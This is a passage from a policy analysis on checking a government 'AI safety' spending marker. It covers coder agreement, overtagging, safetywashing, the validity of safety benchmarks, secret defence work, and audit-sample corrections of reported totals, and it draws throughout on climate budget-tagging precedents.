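A safety marker would inherit all the main weaknesses of the older systems, and most would probably be worse because people disagree about what AI safety is, nobody can measure the harm that a project prevents, and some of the work is secret. Two could be milder, because research councils often publish more about their grants than aid donors do about their projects, and computing facilities usually log who uses them. No check removes these weaknesses, but re-checking a random sample of labelled and unlabelled grants would at least let a government correct its total.

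### Officials who score their own projects

Officials usually label the spending they manage, and researchers who re-coded climate aid concluded that between a fifth and three quarters of the scores were too high. Self-assessment should be slightly less of a problem for AI research. The US National Science Foundation, for example, publishes abstracts of its grants, which give outsiders far more information than the short descriptions in the OECD's aid database.

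One check is to have a second coder score the same grant without seeing the first score. This is useful only if careful coders usually agree. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to label 69,290 conference papers based on written definitions of AI safety and AI ethics, and a second model relabeled samples of them. Two other studies measured agreement between people: *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), on software engineering papers, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which 16 volunteers scored reports on AI models.

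| What the coders judged | Who they were | Same answer | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a paper is about AI safety or ethics | Two models | 98% | 0.89 |
| Whether safety or ethics is more than a side note in it | Two models | 85% | 0.46 |
| Which of 22 problems a software paper addresses | Two people | 66% | 0.62 |
| Which of 22 problems a software paper addresses | A model and a person | 67–82% | 0.64–0.80 |
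| How a report on an AI model scores for social impacts | Pairs of people | 85% | 0.75–0.83 |

In the last column, 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

The two models agreed least about how central safety or ethics was to a paper, which is close to the question that separates a score of 0 from a 1. The agreement score of 0.46 overstates the disagreement, because 77 percent of the papers passed and the statistic tends to be lower when results are lopsided. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gives 0.79. Still, officials would probably find it easier to recognise a safety topic than to decide how much it matters to a project, as they do with climate aid.

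A human second coder may not be more consistent than a model. In the software study, the model agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. Disagreement is still useful because it shows which criteria are vague.

A second coder can't catch mistakes that both coders make. A researcher on Silva's study reviewed the 131 labels on which the two models differed and sided with the first model on 73 percent of them. But this doesn't show how often the models agreed on a wrong label.

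### Labels that bring money or credit

Agencies can overtag even without a spending target. None of the countries in the World Bank's *Climate Change Budget Tagging* (2021) had a target for climate spending, yet most reported that this spending had risen after they introduced tags. The review attributes the rise mainly to agencies applying the tag to more programmes, not to governments moving money. A target adds to the temptation to overtag. The EU raised its figures for climate research in Horizon 2020 while the programme was behind its target.

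AI safety is probably more exposed to this than climate, because almost any improvement to a model can be described as making it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety, and describes three ways it happens. People assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers write grant applications to suit funders who care about safety.

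A marker could encourage the last of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* suggests that the National Science Foundation could ask every AI applicant to explain how their project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour projects that might. This would give officials useful information for scoring, but applicants would also learn to write a paragraph about safety. Language models make such a paragraph easier to write, and *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that their use is growing in US federal research funding.

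The best protection is to separate the people who assign scores from those who have to meet the target. A research council could propose a score for each grant and a national statistics office could confirm it. Indonesia does something similar for climate spending. Ministries tag their own spending, the planning ministry's climate secretariat checks the tags with them, the environment ministry validates the result and the finance ministry endorses it.

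The drawback of separation is that the people furthest from a project know least about it. The World Bank advises leaving the tagging to the agencies that run the programmes, partly for this reason and partly because tagging makes their officials think about the climate. Separation also doesn't stop applicants from exaggerating, since the statistics office would read the same proposal as the research council. Component costing does more to limit exaggeration, because a paragraph about safety adds nothing to the total unless the applicant also budgets for a safety task.

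### Fixed percentages for mixed projects

Governments don't agree on how much of a partly relevant programme to count. According to the World Bank, Ghana counts 100 percent of the cost of programmes with the strongest link to climate, Cambodia 80 percent and Moldova 70 percent. All three count 50 percent in the middle category, which looks more like a convenient round number than a measurement.

A fixed percentage would suit mixed AI projects even less, because safety may take up half of one project's budget and a hundredth of another's. But the main costs of AI research are staff and computing, and employers and computing centres often keep records of both. The weakness could be milder than in climate spending, provided officials use these records.

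Costing only a random sample of grants would save work but make the total less certain. Suppose officials examine 40 mixed projects of similar size and find an average safety share of 10 percent, with most projects between 0 and 25 percent. The true average is then probably between 5 and 15 percent. If all the mixed projects cost €80 million in total, the safety part is probably between €4 million and €12 million. That range is wide, but all of it is well below the €32 million that the EU's 40 percent coefficient would give.

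An average can also fit robots well and computing facilities badly, so officials would need separate samples for very different kinds of project.

Costing becomes harder if a government wants to count only the spending that a policy aim adds. Bangladesh tries to do this for climate. It treats seed production and storage as entirely relevant to climate, but estimates that 40 percent of the spending would have happened anyway, so it counts 60 percent. Doing the same for AI safety would require officials to guess how much engineers would have tested without the safety aim, and sampling can't make that guess more reliable.

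### Good intentions counted as results

A marker that records stated aims can overstate what a government has achieved, because the government may never spend the money, or the research it funds may not make any AI system safer.

The first problem would be no worse for AI and is fairly easy to fix. According to the World Bank's *Measure to manage*, very few countries track what they actually spend on the items they tag. The OECD points out that officials can follow payments as they happen if the tag is part of the government's financial software. A research council could store the safety score in the system it uses to pay grants.

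The second problem would be much worse, because safety has no unit like a tonne of carbon. Researchers often report results as scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Funders therefore need to know whether safety benchmarks measure safety.

Ren and colleagues tested whether some safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. Then they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and they treat anything below 40 percent as low.

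The correlation with model capability was 79 percent for MT-Bench, a test of whether a model gives answers people prefer. A developer could therefore score higher just by training a larger model. For three tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, the correlations were between −28 and −43 percent, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse.

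The choice of metric alone can reverse the result. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers it assigns 70 percent confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only a 20 percent correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even when calibration does not.

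Those models are now old, but newer studies have found similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety property, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. Whether another AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the property they were supposed to measure. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

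In one widely reported bias test, for example, a model is told that Maria and John are going to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by accuracy on this test was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It got the worst score on R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, and recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish a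 model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe.

R-Judge's headline score has a different flaw. About 53 percent of the benchmark's records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

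Safety benchmarks can still be useful. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with scores on a separate jailbreak test, even after the researchers controlled for the models' level of knowledge. Desai and colleagues also note that weak correlations may simply mean that safety has many parts. But benchmark designers often don't say clearly which part they are measuring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard.

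A funder could therefore ask for results from at least two differently designed tests, and for a comparison of the same model before and after the safety work, which would stop researchers from presenting a larger model as a safer one. But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned such rules once a benchmark became popular. Their study also left out interpretability, the research on how models work inside, because it had no well-established benchmarks. This is a large gap because interpretability makes up 35 percent of the safety papers in Silva's study.

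### Research with no known use yet

Even an honest expert may not be able to tell whether a research proposal will help. The EU had this problem with climate research in Horizon 2020, where similar aircraft projects received different coefficients. The problem would be more serious for AI safety, because research makes up more of the spending and experts agree less about what works.

Ren and colleagues found that arguments made in advance were a poor guide to whether a safety test measures something distinct from capability. Researchers have given much the same reasons for studying different kinds of robustness to hostile inputs. Yet models' results on ANLI, an older test built from questions chosen to fool language models, had an 82 percent correlation with capability, while their results on jailbreak tests had a negative correlation. Ren and colleagues add that older tests like ANLI may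 have measured something distinct in earlier models. A grant could therefore deserve its safety score when the funder awards it and look like ordinary AI research five years later.

The best check is probably to record each project's findings when it ends and to have a panel review a random sample of grants after about five years. The panel could note whether other safety researchers had used the results and whether the work had mainly made models more capable.

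The answers would come too late to correct the year's total. Panel members would probably come from the same small field and might be reluctant to call a colleague's work useless. They might also judge failed projects too harshly, even though ruling out a promising idea can be worth the money.

### Secret defence work

Secrecy matters much more for AI than for aid, where most spending is public. Military research makes up about a fifth of the US AI research in NITRD's figures for fiscal 2024, and classified programmes may add to that. Some military research is safety work by any definition, such as testing whether a targeting system fails in bad weather, but outsiders can't sample the projects that are secret.

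An auditor with security clearance could draw the sample instead. The auditor would publish only a rounded safety total for all secret projects and the share of the money that failed the re-check. Readers could then see whether the defence ministry was labelling its projects carefully, without being told what any of the projects were.

Readers would have to trust the auditor, who might depend on the ministry for access and technical advice. If there were only a few secret projects, even a rounded total could reveal too much. Governments should therefore publish the total for secret projects separately and apply any spending target only to civilian work. Otherwise a minister short of a target could fill the gap with projects that outsiders couldn't examine.

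### When the vocabulary changes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for the old names in later budgets would find nothing, although both bodies continued to test AI models. The British institute's scope also changed, as the government said it would not focus on bias.

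Climate terms have been more stable, but they still miss a lot of relevant spending. In a 2012 review of Bangladesh's budget, only 19 of more than 13,500 budget codes referred directly to climate change, according to the World Bank's *Technical Annex*. The reviewers had to use a broader definition to find relevant spending under the other codes.

Politics can make word counts even less reliable. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that the share of National Science Foundation awards containing terms about diversity, equity and inclusion fell from 34 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2025. The article presents the fall as a success for President Trump. Some of the fall may reflect different research and some may reflect researchers describing the same work in different words, and a word count can't separate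 the two.

Language models are better at handling words with several meanings, such as "alignment", which can mean lining up two images or making an AI system pursue the right goals. But they still need a definition of safety, and that definition can change the total more than any coding error. Silva counts 2,182 safety papers under a narrow definition that centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risks. Adding the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, which Silva classes as ethics, would raise the count by 81 percent.

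Silva argues that the narrow definition treats harm to Black people as mere bias and other harms as catastrophes. Only eight of the safety papers mention race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definition puts most work on social bias in the ethics category. But that also strengthens the case for recording the type of harm in a separate field, as the draft marker would allow.

The best check is to score the same sample of grants under the old and new rules whenever the wording changes. If the sample contains €50 million of safety work under the old rules and €60 million under the new ones, the new rules raise the total by 20 percent, and only a larger rise in reported spending would suggest more safety work. The comparison doesn't help if applicants have changed how they describe their work. Coders can reduce that problem by looking at the tasks in the budget instead of the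 language in the summary.

### Correcting the total with an audit sample

An audit can correct a published total without examining every grant:

corrected total = R × p ÷ q

Here R is the amount that officials tagged, p is the share of it that passes re-checking, and q is the share of all qualifying spending that officials tagged. If R is €100 million, p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, then officials tagged €60 million correctly (R times p). That is 80 percent of all qualifying spending, so the total is €60 million divided by 0.8, or €75 million.

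In this case officials wrongly tagged €40 million and missed €15 million. An auditor who checked only the tagged grants would report €60 million, a fifth less than the true amount of €75 million.

The tagged grants contain no information about q, because qualifying money that officials missed is by definition somewhere else. The auditor therefore has to sample the untagged grants. If U is the money in those grants and m is the share of it that qualifies, then:

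q = (R × p) ÷ (R × p + U × m)

If the untagged AI grants are worth €1,500 million and 1 percent of that qualifies, officials missed €15 million, and q is 60 ÷ 75, or 0.8.

A 1 percent share is hard to measure. If an auditor reads 200 untagged grants of similar size and finds two that qualify, the true share could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. The missing amount would then be between about €2 million and €54 million, and the corrected total between €62 million and €114 million.

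Machine screening can narrow this range. Suppose a model flags €150 million of untagged grants that might involve safety, and the auditor reads 200 of them and finds that 20 qualify. The flagged group then probably contains between €9 million and €23 million of untagged safety spending, which gives a corrected total of €69 million to €83 million. The auditor would still have to read some of the grants the model didn't flag, because a few of those will also qualify.

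The auditor's mistakes matter more among untagged grants because so few of them qualify. If reviewers accept 1 percent of the unrelated money, they will wrongly add about €15 million, as much as the qualifying money that officials missed. A second person should therefore check every untagged grant that a reviewer wants to add.

The Federation of American Scientists has already done most of this for one American funder, the National Science Foundation's computing directorate. Its researchers searched for the directorate's AI grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using deliberately broad terms such as "machine learning". They found about 1,000 grants a year and read the titles and abstracts of 100 chosen at random from each year. They estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money went mainly to making AI more interpretable, robust, fair or protective of privacy. Including projects with at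 least a partial focus on these subjects raised the average to about 18 percent.

The National Science Foundation spent nearly $800 million a year on AI research, of which programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI received only about $20 million. Grants from these programmes are the easiest to tag, like the $10.9 million that the foundation announced for research on safe AI systems. If 10 to 15 percent of the $800 million was for trustworthy AI, the real amount was $80 million to $120 million, and a tag covering only the dedicated programmes would have had a q of about 0.17 to 0.25.

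This is only a rough estimate, because the sample covered one directorate and "trustworthy AI" is broader than most definitions of AI safety. The figures for single subjects are even less reliable. Interpretability received about 2 percent of the money, which could mean just one or two grants in a sample of 100 a year. The researchers also warn that their sorting depended heavily on individual judgement. Even so, the study suggests that a government that tagged only programmes with "safety" or "trustworthy" in their names could miss much more safety research than it wrongly included.

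### What the checks would cost

The World Bank found that tagging can be a significant burden on budget officials, especially when every ministry and local authority has to tag its spending, when there are several tags, and when officials must tag small parts of projects. High staff turnover makes tagging harder. The bank expects complex systems to collapse without strong political support or outside money.

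The burden should be lighter for AI safety, because far fewer bodies fund AI research than spend on climate. In the Philippines, 1,760 local governments are supposed to tag their investment plans, and many don't comply. A safety marker might involve about a dozen agencies in a typical country, but it needs component costing, which is the most laborious method.

The workloads below are guesses for a research council that awards 3,000 grants a year. They show how the checks compare, not what any government has spent.

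| Check | Assumed work per year | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing scores and costs for each project | A few days, if abstracts are already public | Absurd labels and very large errors | Secret work, and anything nobody bothers to read |
| Machine screening of all grants | One to two weeks, mostly to check the results | Grants that officials forgot to tag | Safety work that the abstract doesn't mention |
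| Second coders for 300 grants | 100 hours, at 20 minutes each | Vague criteria and careless scores | Mistakes that both coders make |
| A separate body that confirms every score | 250 hours, at 5 minutes each | Scores that someone raised to meet a target | Exaggeration in the proposal itself |
| External audit of 50 projects | 100 days, at two days each | Inflated costs and work that never happened | Errors in small or unsampled projects |

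Publishing project-level data should come first, because it costs little and lets other people do some of the checking. Most of the studies that re-coded aid projects were possible only because the OECD publishes donors' scores.

Machine screening is nearly as cheap, and some of the tools exist. The National Science Foundation's list of its AI uses includes a language model that assigns each proposal to one of eight budget areas, such as artificial intelligence. A safety marker would need a separate yes-or-no answer, because one proposal can be about both microelectronics and safety. The screen's count also shouldn't be published as the total. The first pass of Silva's study deliberately kept doubtful cases and selected 3,172 safety papers, but a more detailed second pass confirmed only 2,182. Stopping after the first pass would have overstated the number by 45 percent.

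External audits cost the most, but only auditors can demand timesheets and computing logs. The European Court of Auditors reused projects from its other audits when it checked the EU's climate spending. A national audit office could similarly save money by adding a few safety questions to its regular audits of research funders. A full audit every three or four years would probably be enough if second coders checked a sample between audits.

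Too much checking can also damage a marker. The Philippine government asked agencies to document the climate aim, expected outcome and relevance of everything they tagged, so that its Climate Change Commission could review the forms. The number of agencies tagging anything fell sharply, because many lacked the staff for the extra paperwork. The remaining labels may have been more accurate (a higher p), but the total covered less of the government (a lower q). A safety marker could avoid this by requiring a one-line reason for each score and asking for full documents only from the grants in the audit sample.
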